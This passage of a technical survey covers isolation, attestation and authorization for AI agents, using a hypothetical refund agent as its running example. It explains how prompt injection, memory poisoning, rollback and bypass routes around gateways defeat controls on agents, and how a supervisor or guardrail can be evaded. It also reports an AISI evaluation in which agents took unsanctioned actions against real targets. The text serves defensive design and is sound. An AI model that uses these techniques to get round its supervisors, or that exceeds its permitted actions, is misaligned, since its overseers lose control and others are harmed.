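The shop would have a more basic problem, because KNOX trusts the user's request and treats only outside content as hostile. If a customer asks for a $5,000 refund, the planning model may include it in its list, and the monitor will then allow it. The attestation would prove that the policy came from the customer's request and that nobody had altered it. The $50 limit has to come from a separate rule that the customer cannot influence. Fixing every value in advance is also difficult when the agent has to look up the mug's price during the task.

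### Omega's nested domains

Running each agent in its own confidential virtual machine makes agents slow to start and limits how many a server can hold. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured start-up time of about 18 seconds and cites a limit of roughly 500 such machines per server. The paper's system, Omega, runs many agents in one AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine and separates them with privilege levels that the processor enforces inside it.

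A small monitor has the highest privilege. The platform software and an orchestrator containing the policy engine run below it. The agents have the lowest privilege, so they cannot read or change the memory of the levels above. They have no direct network access, and every tool call or message to another agent goes through the policy engine, which uses Open Policy Agent.

Rules can limit how often an agent uses a tool. In one of the paper's examples, hidden text tells a shopping agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs, and a rule is meant to keep the agent to one purchase. But the rule as printed permits calls to "buy_item" and counts calls to "but_item", a typing error, so the count would never reach the limit. Attestation could correctly confirm that Omega had applied the rule with this error in it.

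The main weakness in the evidence is that the prototype does not yet include the privilege levels. Bodea and colleagues also tested it without the measured start-up process, so the results support Omega's speed more than its isolation. Each step of a task took 5% to 20% less time than with one confidential machine per agent, but 36% more than with containers. From a separate measurement, they estimate that switching between privilege levels would add at most 0.03%.

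They also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that if a user accepts an Omega attestation report, a genuine Omega system computed the result for that user's request. The proof covers the exchange of messages and assumes that the hardware's reports are sound. It does not cover the Linux-based platform or the Python orchestrator.

Omega checks each component before use. Bodea and colleagues assume that the component then behaves as measured, and they exclude later compromise from their threat model. If an attacker exploits a flaw to take over the orchestrator while it is running, the orchestrator's measurement stays valid.

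### Proof-of-Guardrail and its authors' warnings

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of developers who advertise a safety check and then leave it out. A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's messages or actions. Jin and colleagues put a public guardrail and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a Nitro Enclave. The enclave's measurement covers the guardrail and the program around it. The developer's configuration of the agent loads afterwards, so it remains private and unmeasured.

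Each attestation report contains a hash of the user's message and the agent's response, so a user can check that this response came from a system running the published guardrail. A payment provider could use the same method to require proof that a shop had run an agreed refund check.

In simulated attacks, verification detected every change to the guardrail's code, the report or the response. The enclave made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower, and each report added a tenth of a second. The server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, mainly because the enclave needs more memory.

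Jin and colleagues warn against treating the system as "proof of safety", because a guardrail can run exactly as published and still be wrong. In their tests, the content filter Llama Guard 3 recognised only 54% of unsafe material, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was harmless. Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can also look for inputs that fool it and present a valid proof with the misleading answer.

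Jin and colleagues also warn that the unmeasured agent may be able to bypass the guardrail if it can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave. They suggest letting developers load only written instructions, not executable code. This would not be enough for an agent with a command-line tool in the same enclave, since the agent could write the code itself.

### Airlock: separate machines for the agent and its supervisor

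KNOX runs the agent and its monitor in one virtual machine, under one kernel. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that a capable agent may take over that kernel and may also have help from a hostile host. They compare three places for the supervisor, and their system, Airlock, puts the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines to address these threats.

| Where the supervisor runs | What protects it from the agent | What protects it from the host |
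|---|---|---|
| On an ordinary host | Host software, such as containers or a hypervisor | Nothing |
| In the agent's confidential virtual machine | That machine's own software | The processor and its firmware |
| In its own confidential virtual machine | The processor and its firmware | The processor and its firmware |

When the supervisor runs in the agent's machine, the cloud operator cannot read the rules, but an agent that controls the kernel can rewrite both the rules and the log. In Airlock, an agent that controls the kernel would control only its own machine.

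The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk. It has one virtual device for connections and one for files, and both lead to the supervisor's machine through memory that the host cannot read. Abdollahi and colleagues extended Arm CCA's monitor program to enforce this. The monitor checks the measurements of both machines before it sets up the shared memory. It also stops the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host, and neither machine can change these settings later.

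Airlock uses NVIDIA's OpenShell but moves its supervisor and gateway into the second machine. Network requests still go from the broker to the supervisor, which checks them against the network policy. The agent has only a fake key, which the supervisor replaces with the real one in requests that the policy allows. An attacker who controls the broker and the agent's kernel can forge requests, but has no other permitted route to the network. Even if the agent found another route, it would have only the fake key. Before opening a new encrypted web connection, Airlock writes a record to an external ledger and waits for confirmation.

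The supervisor does not check whether a refund is justified. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude misuse of permitted services, so the shop's gateway still has to apply the $50 rule.

Files work similarly. The supervisor's machine controls the disk and checks every file request from the agent's machine. Its policy can set different permissions for different user accounts, but the agent's kernel supplies the account number on each request, so an attacker who controls that kernel could claim to be the account with the widest access. The shop should therefore keep its rules and refund records out of the shared folder.

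The external ledger is Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. Airlock links each record to the previous one by its hash and sends the file records to the ledger every two seconds. It also sends a signal every ten seconds when nothing happens, so an auditor can tell an idle agent from a broken log.

If an attacker later takes over the supervisor's machine, the records already in the ledger remain. The attacker could suppress records of the last few seconds of file activity and unencrypted web requests, and any later records are unreliable. Entries have a size limit, so the ledger may hold only a count of some records from a busy period. The ledger lists connections and file operations but not refund amounts, so the shop still needs its own record of approvals.

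### What Airlock's tests measured

No commercial processor with Arm CCA was available when Abdollahi and colleagues tested Airlock. They checked that it worked in QEMU, a program that imitates a computer, and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+ board. The board lacks CCA's hardware protections, so the protected area was emulated in software. The timings are therefore approximate, and the tests provide no evidence that the hardware boundary would withstand an attack. The case for Airlock's security rests on a written analysis.

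The researchers gave OpenClaw 12 tasks and ran each one six times per configuration. The baseline was unmodified OpenShell in a single confidential virtual machine. The mean time per task rose from 85.7 seconds to 91.4 with Airlock, and to 95.0 with the ledger. Local system time, which excludes the language model and remote tools, rose by 33%, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. The effect on the total was small because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model.

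These averages include some chance variation. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% faster with Airlock, probably because the agent happened to take fewer steps. Abdollahi and colleagues also did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

Throughput between the agent's machine and the supervisor's was 51% to 70% lower than between two processes in one machine, although very short messages arrived slightly sooner. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%. When a program forced each small write to disk immediately, as databases often do, throughput fell by 35% and the typical delay was 2.5 times as long. The ledger added about a quarter of a second to each new encrypted connection.

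Airlock's interface is narrow, but its trusted computing base still includes a complete Linux kernel, OpenShell's supervisor and gateway, and the software behind both virtual devices. All of these must handle hostile input from the agent correctly. The design does not protect against physical attacks or denial of service, cannot rule out every hidden channel to the host, and needs additional software to detect a rollback of the disk. A version for Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP would require the chipmaker's cooperation, and the SEV-SNP version would be harder.

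*AgenTEE* (2026), an earlier system with a similar layout, puts the agent's software and outside applications in separate Arm CCA machines, with less than 5.15% overhead. It has a different purpose, which is to protect private models and agent code from the device's operating system. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that it does not consider malicious agents.

### Attestation as evidence about an agent

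Knowing exactly which program is running helps a good deal in predicting what ordinary software will do. It helps less with an agent, because the same program with the same model may issue a proper refund after one complaint and an improper one after another. Abdollahi and colleagues note that attestation cannot show that an agent is honest, or that no attacker has taken over the software since it was measured.

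The measurement may not cover the model. In the tests of Airlock and Proof-of-Guardrail, the agent called a model on a provider's servers, so the attestation report could identify the program that sent the request but not the model. KNOX and Omega run their models in protected hardware and include them in the evidence, which identifies the model but doesn't make it trustworthy.

Some researchers therefore want to attest actions as well as code. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system for agents on supercomputers. The system, also called AEGIS but unrelated to the router, attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job. This is closer to what the shop wants to know, but it depends on the constraints being right and on the system observing every relevant action.

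"Attestation" can also mean something much weaker than a hardware report. In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026), the software that carries out an agent's actions proves its identity with a tag made from a shared secret key. The isolation step runs in the same process as everything else, and the paper states that it "must not be read as TEE evidence". *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares the agent's model, tools and instructions with approved versions, also within one process. It does not measure the program, the container or the host. Both papers disclose these limits, but a product description based on such a design might omit them.

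An assessor should ask who signs the report, what its hash covers and when the system took the measurement. It also helps to ask whether the evidence would differ if a customer's message had steered the agent an hour earlier. A start-up measurement would be the same either way. KNOX's chain of actions or Airlock's ledger might show a blocked request or an unusual connection, but a $50 refund that the rules allow would look like any other refund.

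## Failures that stronger isolation does not prevent

The shop can lose money even if every process, container, virtual machine and enclave in its refund system stays intact. This is because isolation stops only attempts to cross a boundary, and many harmful refunds involve no such attempt.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem in July 2026 while testing how well models could attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, all inside virtual machines. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet that targeted real people and organisations. No agent escaped from its sandbox or tried to. The agents acted through internet access that AISI had allowed so that they could download tools.

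AISI found no resulting harm, though in several cases only an alert person prevented it. The figures don't show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and a mistake in some task descriptions made the task appear to have no permitted solution. One model also accounted for 17 of the 19 actions.

An agent can go rogue without defeating its isolation. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure. A containment failure is one in which the agent does defeat the isolation.

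### Routes around the gateway

The shop's gateway checks only the refunds that reach it. Suppose the agent can also send e-mail, and a customer writes a message persuading it to ask the accounts department for a $400 bank transfer. A clerk who trusts the agent's address makes the payment. The $50 rule is still in force, but the system lacks complete mediation because this payment never passed through the gateway.

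Direct network connections are a more common route. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by Cloudflare, Silverlock argues that checks on tool calls offer no protection if the agent can open any connection. Silverlock therefore wants a second check, on all outgoing traffic, that fails independently of the first. A request that exploits a bug in the first check still has to pass the network rules, and a mistake in the network rules doesn't give the agent access to any new tools.

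The shop can look for payments without a matching approval and for connections to the payment provider from any machine other than the one that runs the payments process. These checks help only if someone is watching the results. In AISI's tests, the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but general security monitoring did not flag unusual outgoing data until 28 July. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it has since tightened internet access and now monitors evaluations as they run.

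### Credentials within the agent's reach

A developer at the shop might put the payment key in the agent's settings for a test and forget to remove it. Even in a perfect sandbox, the agent could then copy the key into a reply to a customer. The design in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* requires that the agent hold no such keys, and the gateway adds the credential only after it has approved a request.

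Silverlock points out that companies often give agents keys designed for long-lived software. These keys outlast the agent's task and remain in memory, logs and settings, where an attacker can find them. A safer credential expires with the task and works only with a second key that the agent never receives. Under the DPoP standard, each request must include a proof signed with the second key. The proof covers the request's type and address but not its contents, so it would not reveal that someone had changed an amount in the request from $35 to $50.

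The payment provider's log may show that the key was used from an unfamiliar address or when no refund task was running. The shop can also search the agent's saved conversations for the text of its keys.

### Details that the agent supplies

Suppose a second rule limits each refund to the price of the item, and the gateway takes that price from the tool call. A complaint persuades the agent that a $12 mug cost $48. The decision point applies both rules correctly and approves a $48 refund, because that is no more than the stated price and is below $50. The shop overpays by $36.

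*Controlled Autonomy* sets out where each detail should come from. The requester's identity, role and organisation come from a signed token, and the control system calculates the risk scores itself. The gateway observes which tool the agent calls and with what values. This shows what the agent is asking for, but the mug's price and the total of past refunds have to come from the shop's own records. The experiments did not test whether an attacker could corrupt these sources, because a program generated all the details.

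The shop can find this failure by comparing the values in its decision log with its order records. A logged price of $48 for a $12 mug means the gateway accepted the price supplied by the agent.

### Changes between the check and the payment

An approved refund may wait in a queue before the execution layer pays it. If someone changes the amount during that time, the shop pays a sum that nobody approved. Silverlock's remedy is to freeze the complete request, including the amount and the recipient, and execute the same copy that the decision point checked. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) suggests putting a hash of these details in the approval. The execution layer recomputes the hash before paying, and a mismatch reveals the change.

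The permission can also change while the request stays the same. If a manager lowers the limit to $20 at noon, a $35 refund approved at 11:59 may still go out at 12:05. OWASP, which publishes security guidance, calls this Workflow Authorization Drift. Its example is a purchasing agent that keeps using an earlier approval after its user's spending limit has fallen.

Shajari proposes numbering each state of an agent's authority. An approval issued under number 41 carries that number. When the agent's authority changes, the current number becomes 42, and the execution layer rejects the old approval. The agent then has to apply again under the new limits.

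In a test with a trading agent, Shajari's prototype rejected an outdated approval before it made any call to a simulated broker. A valid approval remained usable after an irrelevant change to a dashboard's colour theme. The test sent the old approval directly to a local gateway, so it shows that the comparison works but not that it works with a real queue or an outside provider. With a real provider, the result depends on where the comparison takes place.

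| Where the shop compares the numbers | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| At the gateway, when the request arrives | The limit changes while the refund is in the queue |
| In the execution layer, just before it calls the provider | The limit changes before the provider accepts the payment |
| In one database transaction with the change it authorizes | Nothing outdated enters that database, but an outside payment is not covered |
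| At the payment provider | The provider has to support the comparison, and few shops can demand that |

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) uses leases, which are permissions that can lapse. Every protected action needs a lease that is valid at that moment, and a single lease must cover everything the action does. Otherwise, an agent with one lease to read order histories and another to write to customers could combine them to send one customer's history to a different customer. The paper compares this to the confused deputy.

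An assessor can look for payments that were made after a rule change but relied on an approval given before it. The log must record when each payment was approved and when it was made.

### Containers that keep withdrawn permissions

A new rule in the policy database does not automatically change a container that is already running. Suppose the agent's container started with access to a folder of customers' delivery photos, and a manager withdraws that permission at noon. The gateway denies the next tool call for a photo, but code in the container can still open the folder directly. The kernel allows this because it is correctly enforcing the permissions set when the container started.

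Shajari proposes that the system reject approvals tied to the old configuration and reconfigure or replace the container before taking any other consequential action. This part of the design is untested. It would suit a system such as NVIDIA's OpenShell, where operators already have to recreate the sandbox to change its file rules.

A permission can also become unjustified without any change to the rules. Shajari separates whether evidence is genuine from whether it applies to present conditions. If the shop replaces its language model, last month's test results are still genuine, but they describe a different model. When the market became unlike those in the agent's evaluation, the trading prototype cut the agent's maximum order from $10,000 to $1,000 and ended its right to trade with real money. It restored both when the market returned to normal. The method works only if someone has recorded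 in advance which permissions depend on which conditions, and the system detects when those conditions change.

A container that started before the latest rule change is a sign of this failure. An assessor should compare the container's start time with the time of that change, then list the folders and network destinations the container can actually reach.

### Rollback: why a valid signature is not enough

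Suppose the shop's rule bundle 12 raised the refund limit to $200 for December, and bundle 13 returned it to $50 in January. In February, a hostile administrator puts bundle 12 back on the disk and restarts the decision point, which runs in an enclave.

1. The decision point checks the signature. It is valid, because the shop did sign bundle 12.
2. The hashes match, because nobody has altered the file.
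3. The attestation report looks the same as before, because it covers the program and not the bundle.
4. The decision point loads the old rules and approves a refund of $180.

A valid signature shows who issued the rules and that they are unchanged, but not that they are the issuer's latest. An expiry date in each bundle would limit how long old rules could be reused, but only if the administrator cannot set back the clock.

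An enclave does not stop someone from replacing stored data with an older version. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman) explains that a trusted execution environment protects a program only while it runs. If someone replaces the data while the power is off, the program cannot detect the change when it restarts, because the enclave lost the contents of its memory when it stopped.

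*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an enclave that guards a bank balance of 300. The account holder sends 100 to one person and 200 to another, leaving nothing. The attacker then restarts the enclave with the first saved balance and sends another 100. In the shop, restoring an old refund record in the same way would let a customer collect $35 for order 8812 twice. An attacker can also do this without an old file by starting two copies of the enclave and sending all updates to one and all queries to the other.

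### Counters

The basic remedy is a counter that can only go up and that the attacker cannot change. Each time the enclave saves its data, it increases the counter and stores the new number with the data. When it next starts, it compares the stored number with the counter. If the stored number is lower, the data has been rolled back.

Intel supplied such a counter with SGX, but Matetic and colleagues found it slow and fragile. Each increase took 80 to 250 milliseconds. The memory that stored it wore out after about 1.05 million writes, so a program that saved its data every 250 milliseconds would wear it out in three days. Reinstalling Intel's software or removing a battery from the machine deleted all the counters.

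ROTE therefore stores each enclave's counter in enclaves on other machines. After a restart, the enclave retrieves the latest number from them before it accepts its saved data. To tolerate f compromised processors and u unreachable machines, the group needs n = f + 2u + 1 members, so tolerating one of each requires four. Within these limits, Matetic and colleagues show that an attacker can get the enclave to accept old data only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. An update added 1 to 2 milliseconds on a fast local network, while updates between distant sites took hundreds of milliseconds.

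### Append-only ledgers

*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) describes a cloud service that does this job with a ledger, a list that programs can add entries to but nobody can remove entries from. Small programs called endorsers run in trusted execution environments. They keep the newest entry of each ledger in protected memory and have no command for going back to an earlier one. The shop could use Nimble for its rules.

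1. The build server stores bundle 13 on an ordinary disk and adds the bundle's hash to the ledger as entry 13. Its signature covers both the hash and the entry number, so nobody can add bundle 12 again as entry 14.
2. When the decision point starts, it asks for the newest entry and sends a random number with the question.
3. The endorsers sign the newest entry together with the random number. The decision point requires enough of these signatures to form a quorum. A recorded answer from December would contain the wrong random number.
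4. The decision point compares the entry with the bundle on the disk. If the administrator has restored bundle 12, they differ, and the decision point stops.

A crash between storing the bundle and adding the entry would leave the disk one version ahead of the ledger. The build server can detect this by comparing the version numbers, then add the missing entry.

Nimble is fast enough for the refund record as well as the rules. With storage in memory, it handled about 50,000 requests per second in roughly 3 milliseconds each. With Microsoft's Azure Tables, it handled about 3,000 writes per second at 30 milliseconds each. Angel and colleagues also produced a machine-checked proof that the core protocol is safe, even when the provider replaces endorsers. The design does not cover physical attacks or side channels, and a hostile provider can still refuse to run the service.

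Nimble's ledger tells a program which data is newest, whereas Airlock's records what an agent did. Neither helps against a stolen manager's login.

Without a counter or a ledger, the shop can still detect a rollback afterwards if the decision point sends its log to another machine, because the log will show the rules' version number dropping from 13 to 12. The shop can detect that an old refund record was restored when the provider's refund total for an order is higher than its own.

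### Permitted actions with a bad purpose

A customer whose mug arrived intact can claim that it broke and ask for $35. The request really comes from the customer, the order is theirs and the amount is within the limit, so the system pays. Only a better decision could prevent this, and *Controlled Autonomy* measured how much such decisions can improve.

The researchers generated 2,000 artificial requests, 1,093 of them hostile, and passed them through increasingly strict checks. They repeated this with ten sets of requests. An external policy engine raised the share of attacks blocked by an average of 6.2 percentage points compared with rules based only on the requester's role. Most of the gain came from one rule, that a requester may reach only their own organisation's data. The policy engine added 2.3 points compared with a system that already had this rule, and it wrongly denied about 4%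 of legitimate requests. Verifying the requester's credentials and the software's attestation added another 0.8 points.

Several kinds of attack often succeeded even with every check on. The table gives the results for the main set of requests, with examples of what each kind could look like in the shop.

| Type of attack | Example in the shop | Still succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | A false note in the agent's memory that a customer is always owed a refund | 57.9% |
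| Policy conflict | Two refund rules that contradict each other | 48.1% |
| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in a complaint | 46.6% |
| Tool abuse | Refunds for goods that arrived intact | 20.8% |
| Data exfiltration | Customer data in an ordinary message | 10.0% |
| Access to another organisation's data | A refund on another shop's order | 0% |

The attacks that succeeded all used permitted tools on permitted data, so only a risk score could detect them. At the strictest threshold, the system blocked 99.9% of attacks but also denied 90% of legitimate requests.

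The researchers also tested a gateway on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which hidden text is meant to misdirect an agent. The gateway required anything the agent sent to go to a recipient named in the user's request or listed in the organisation's directory. It also required a matching word in the request for any high-risk action, such as a deletion. Of 588 cases in which the attacker's goal required a change or a message, the gateway blocked 523, or 88.9%. It allowed every necessary step in 91 of 97 ordinary tasks.

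It did best in banking, where it stopped 143 of 144 attacks, because a theft needs an unfamiliar account number. It did worst in travel, where it stopped 79 of 120, because the attacker might want only a favourable hotel review. It also let through a harmful link sent to a real colleague, since the colleague was in the directory. A similar rule allowing refunds only to the card that paid for the order would help the shop, but would not detect a customer who lies about a mug.

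These results measure only the decision. The isolation boundary was simulated, so the experiment could not show whether an agent would break out or bypass the gateway. The AgentDojo test replayed prepared tool calls without a live model, which might have tried something else after a refusal. For the artificial requests, the researchers wrote both the attacks and the rules, so a real attacker may do better.

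A misused permission leaves no error in the log, so the shop has to look for patterns across many refunds, such as a customer who reports damage on every order or a sudden cluster of payments just under $50.

### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Silverlock's central rule is to "authorize every action against the task and its accumulated state". A task is one job with a fixed purpose and time limit, such as handling a single complaint. The state includes which sensitive data the agent has already seen, and it can only further restrict what the agent may do next.

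In the shop, the agent may need to read the customer's payment history and write to the courier about a damaged parcel. Each action is harmless alone, but an agent that can do both could follow a hidden instruction to send the payment history to an outsider. Silverlock's model would handle the complaint as follows.

1. Before the agent starts, the system sets a ceiling from an approved template for complaints and the authority of whoever started the task. The agent can never exceed it.
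2. The agent requests the payment history. The gateway fetches it but holds it back.
3. The system withdraws permission to write to the courier. Every enforcement point must confirm the change and discard its remembered decisions. If one fails to answer, the agent doesn't get the history.
4. The agent receives the history. If it now tries to write to the courier, the gateway refuses, and the network rules separately block a direct connection.

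The permission does not return during the task, even if staff approve it. Someone has to start a new task in a fresh sandbox. Silverlock reserves human approval for rare decisions, because people who see constant harmless requests soon approve them without reading them.

The architecture Silverlock describes directly addresses bypass routes, long-lived credentials and outdated decisions, but Silverlock reports no tests of it. The architecture also cannot guarantee that a permitted message is harmless. If the agent may write freely to the customer, it could include someone else's data in the reply. To prevent this, the shop would have to restrict the reply to fixed fields, such as the order number and the amount.

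The accumulated state also covers only one task. Two complaints about order 8812 are separate tasks, so the shop still needs its refund record to enforce a limit per order. A false claim for $35 is consistent with its task at every step.

Silverlock describes agents that serve several people at once as an unsolved problem. If one employee is allowed to see revenue figures and another is not, an agent in their shared channel can leak the figures by reusing an earlier answer. Running a separate task for each person avoids this, but the agent then loses the shared context that made it useful to the group.

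## Choosing a level for each layer and checking the result

A builder has to choose an isolation mechanism separately for the API layer, the policy database and the execution layer, because each faces different attackers. The table ranks the main mechanisms by the quality of the evidence for them, best first. It ranks sandboxes, which confine the code inside them, separately from safeboxes, which keep the host out.

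| Rank | Mechanism | Attacker it answers | What the builder must trust | Best evidence | Main published weakness | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox 1 | seL4 | Code in the execution layer | Hardware, start-up code, configuration | Machine-checked proof | Proof leaves out timing | A small, fixed decision point on its own device |
| Sandbox 2 | pKVM | Code in the execution layer, host kernel | Processor, pKVM | SESIP level 5 certificate | Eight flaws in March 2026 | Layers on an Android device |
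| Sandbox 3= | gVisor | Code in the execution layer | gVisor, part of the host kernel | No published escape flaw in two years, continuous public testing | Some programs don't run | Agent-written code |
| Sandbox 3= | Firecracker | Code in the execution layer | KVM and the host kernel, five imitated devices | Very heavy use at AWS, narrow interface | Two escape-class flaws in 2026 | Agent-written code |
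| Sandbox 5 | WebAssembly in its own process | Code in the execution layer | Compiler, imports, host kernel | Proofs for parts of some compilers | Critical compiler flaws in 2026 | Small tools, compiled rules |
| Sandbox 6 | Read-only container | Code in the execution layer, mainly lasting changes | Host kernel, container software | Long public record of flaws and fixes | Copy Fail, runc escapes | API layer, policy database |
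| Sandbox 7 | Separate process | Code in the execution layer, if the kernel holds | Host kernel, account settings | OpenSSH's use of the design since 2002 | Copy Fail, shared accounts | Reviewed code |
| Safebox 1 | Nitro Enclave | Kernel and administrators of the customer's own server | AWS | Outside review, proofs for one component | Outsiders cannot test the hardware | Decision point, signing key |
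| Safebox 2 | SGX or a confidential virtual machine | Host kernel, cloud operator's software | Chip maker, all software inside | Joint reviews by chip makers and cloud companies | Mior, DDRop | Decision point, payments process |
| Safebox 3 | TrustZone | Android's kernel | Chip maker, phone maker, secure operating system | Certificates for some products | Key-storage flaw in Samsung phones | A manager's approval key |
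| Safebox 4 | Airlock's paired machines | Code in the execution layer, host kernel | Chip maker, supervisor's machine | Written analysis and a prototype | No test on real hardware | Agent and its supervisor |

No mechanism in the table helps against text that steers the agent, and only the rules can limit that steering. The mechanisms also don't reliably withstand a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine.

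seL4 has the best evidence but is rarely the practical choice for an agent's code. A coding agent needs a command line and a compiler, so the builder would have to run a complete operating system on top of seL4, and the proofs would not cover that system.

### Where the order is disputed

gVisor and Firecracker share third place because Firecracker has the stronger boundary and gVisor the better public record. Pillar Security's *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code* compares 14 sandbox products for coding agents and ranks microVMs highest. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that gives every job its own Firecracker microVM, on the grounds that nothing stronger starts fast enough.

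The evidence for gVisor comes from *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), which ran tests inside five products on one Linux server and searched the public record of the software that isolates code in each. It also checked for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes.

| Product | Isolation software | Escape-class flaws, May 2024 to May 2026 | Host details leaked, out of 28 | Continuous public fuzzing | Version in use in May 2026 |
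|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | gVisor | 0 | 2 | Yes | Current |
| e2b, self-hosted | Firecracker | 2 | 0 | No | Unchanged for 399 days |
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | 1 | 1 | No | Unchanged for 471 days |
| microsandbox | libkrun | 0 | 0 | No | Current |
| Daytona | runc (containers) | 4 | 10 | Two narrow tests | Current |

Nobody had demonstrated a full takeover of the host with either Firecracker flaw. AWS may fuzz Firecracker privately, which would not appear in the public record. libkrun's zero is much weaker evidence than gVisor's. libkrun has no published flaws of any kind, no public fuzzing and no academic study, so it may be that nobody has looked for flaws in it.

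The Daytona figures partly reflect that product's settings. Daytona starts its containers in a privileged mode that switches off Docker's seccomp filter and several other restrictions, so a carefully configured read-only container would do better. That container would still share the host's kernel, which had about 3,500 published flaws in the same two years.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to give an overall ranking. Their study assumes one operator running untrusted code on its own machine and excludes side channels and attacks by one customer on another. Their evidence alone is therefore not enough to justify choosing gVisor for a service with many customers.

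Other positions in the ranking depend on the arrangement. Rashie ranks WebAssembly above containers for financial agents, which is right only if the WebAssembly runtime runs in its own process. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for Apple computers, ranks containers below microVMs but describes the comparison between microVMs and Seatbelt, Apple's system for restricting a process through rules the kernel enforces, as harder. Which of those two is stronger depends on the attacker the builder has in mind.

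The ranking reverses when the attacker controls the host. The safeboxes in the table help against a cloud operator, but a Firecracker microVM is no better than a container.

The credentials a layer holds can matter more than the rank of its isolation mechanism. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) points out that an agent with too many permissions still has all its keys when it runs inside a container or microVM. For the shop, a plain process without the payment credential is safer than a microVM that contains it.

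### The refund agent in three settings

| Layer | Internal tool, reviewed code only | Agent-written code for many customers | Untrusted cloud operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| API layer | Read-only container | Read-only container on a machine without customers' code | Confidential virtual machine for the code that reads messages |
| Policy database and decision point | Own account, signed read-only rules | Separate virtual machine, signed read-only rules | Confidential virtual machine, with a ledger against rollback |
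| Execution layer, agent's code | None | One microVM per session | A second confidential virtual machine |
| Execution layer, payments process | Own account, seccomp and Landlock | Separate machine | Confidential virtual machine, or a machine the service owns |

**An internal tool.** Suppose only the shop's staff use the agent, and the execution layer runs only refund code that a colleague has reviewed. Separate accounts and read-only files are enough to protect the credential and the $50 rule. The most likely attack is a complaint that steers the agent, so the shop should put its remaining effort into the rules.

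This arrangement adds very little overhead at run time. The services start once and stay up, so a container's start-up time of about 300 milliseconds doesn't matter, and seccomp and Landlock add about 5 milliseconds to each new command. Most of the effort goes into setting up the accounts and protecting the key that signs the rules.

The shop should not count on staff to make up for missing isolation. Wei found that projects that run tools directly in the host process more often rely on user confirmation or command filtering. The chosen level also stops being adequate once someone lets the agent write a script or install a package, because the execution layer then runs code that nobody has reviewed.

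**A service for many customers.** Suppose the shop sells its agent to other shops, and the agent writes scripts for each of them. Any script may be hostile, and an escape would expose other customers' data. Each session should therefore run in its own microVM, which the service deletes afterwards. gVisor would be a defensible alternative, but Firecracker runs more programs and AWS already uses it to separate customers.

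Scripts sometimes need a customer's own key, such as one for a courier's website. *Tracekit Box* keeps that key outside the microVM, much as OpenShell does. Its proxy on the host adds the key only to requests to approved addresses, and only in one field, then removes it from the replies. Code that escaped to the host might still reach the key, so the shop should run such a proxy on another machine.

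A Firecracker microVM takes 100 to 150 milliseconds to start, according to figures from Wang and Zheng and from Pillar Security. If a task runs 30 commands and each gets a new microVM, start-up adds 3 to 4.5 seconds in total. Using one microVM for the whole session and running each command under Sandlock inside it reduces that to about 0.3 seconds.

Firecracker needs less than 5 MiB of memory per microVM beyond what the guest uses, so 1,000 sessions add less than 5 GiB. Processors may be the larger expense, since a service that uses AWS's Nitro Sandboxes may need twice as many on some servers.

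A payment service that needs protection from its cloud operator should put its decision point and signing key in a confidential virtual machine. An ordinary virtual machine leaves the operator in control, and so does a Nitro Enclave if the operator is AWS. The payments process needs the same protection, because an operator who copied the payment credential could make payments without the decision point's approval.

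The operator could also steal customers' tokens from the agent or the gateway, so the agent needs its own confidential virtual machine, as in Airlock. The part of the API layer that reads messages needs one too. The rest of the API layer, such as billing, can stay on an ordinary server.

Several published figures give a rough idea of the cost.

- Encrypted virtual machines slowed ordinary computing tasks by 13% on average in the tests of Parma.
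- Airlock lengthened an agent's tasks by about 7% in Abdollahi and colleagues' tests, which emulated the hardware.
- An attestation adds at least 200 milliseconds, but the decision point needs one only when it starts.
- A write to a ledger such as Nimble takes 3 to 30 milliseconds, depending on the storage.

A customer would hardly notice these delays. The larger expense is the staff time needed to keep the minimum accepted versions up to date.

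This arrangement does not fully protect against a hostile operator, whose staff could mount a physical attack such as DDRop. If that is a serious concern, the service's owner should keep the signing key and the payments process on their own machine and rent only the rest. The operator can shut down the agent in either case.

### Five questions for an assessor

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Bad answer |
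|---|---|---|
| Who can write the rules? | A list of accounts with write access, and of people who can change that list | "Only administrators", with no list |
| Which routes avoid the enforcement point? | A failed attempt to reach the payment provider from the agent's machine | "We told the agent to use the gateway" |
| What happens when the policy service is down? | A test in which someone stops the service and requests a refund | The refund goes through, or nobody has tried |
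| How fast do patches arrive? | The running version of the isolation software and the dates of its recent updates | The product's version number only |
| Who verifies attestation? | The verifier's name, the hash it expects and a report it rejected | The cloud operator checks its own machines |

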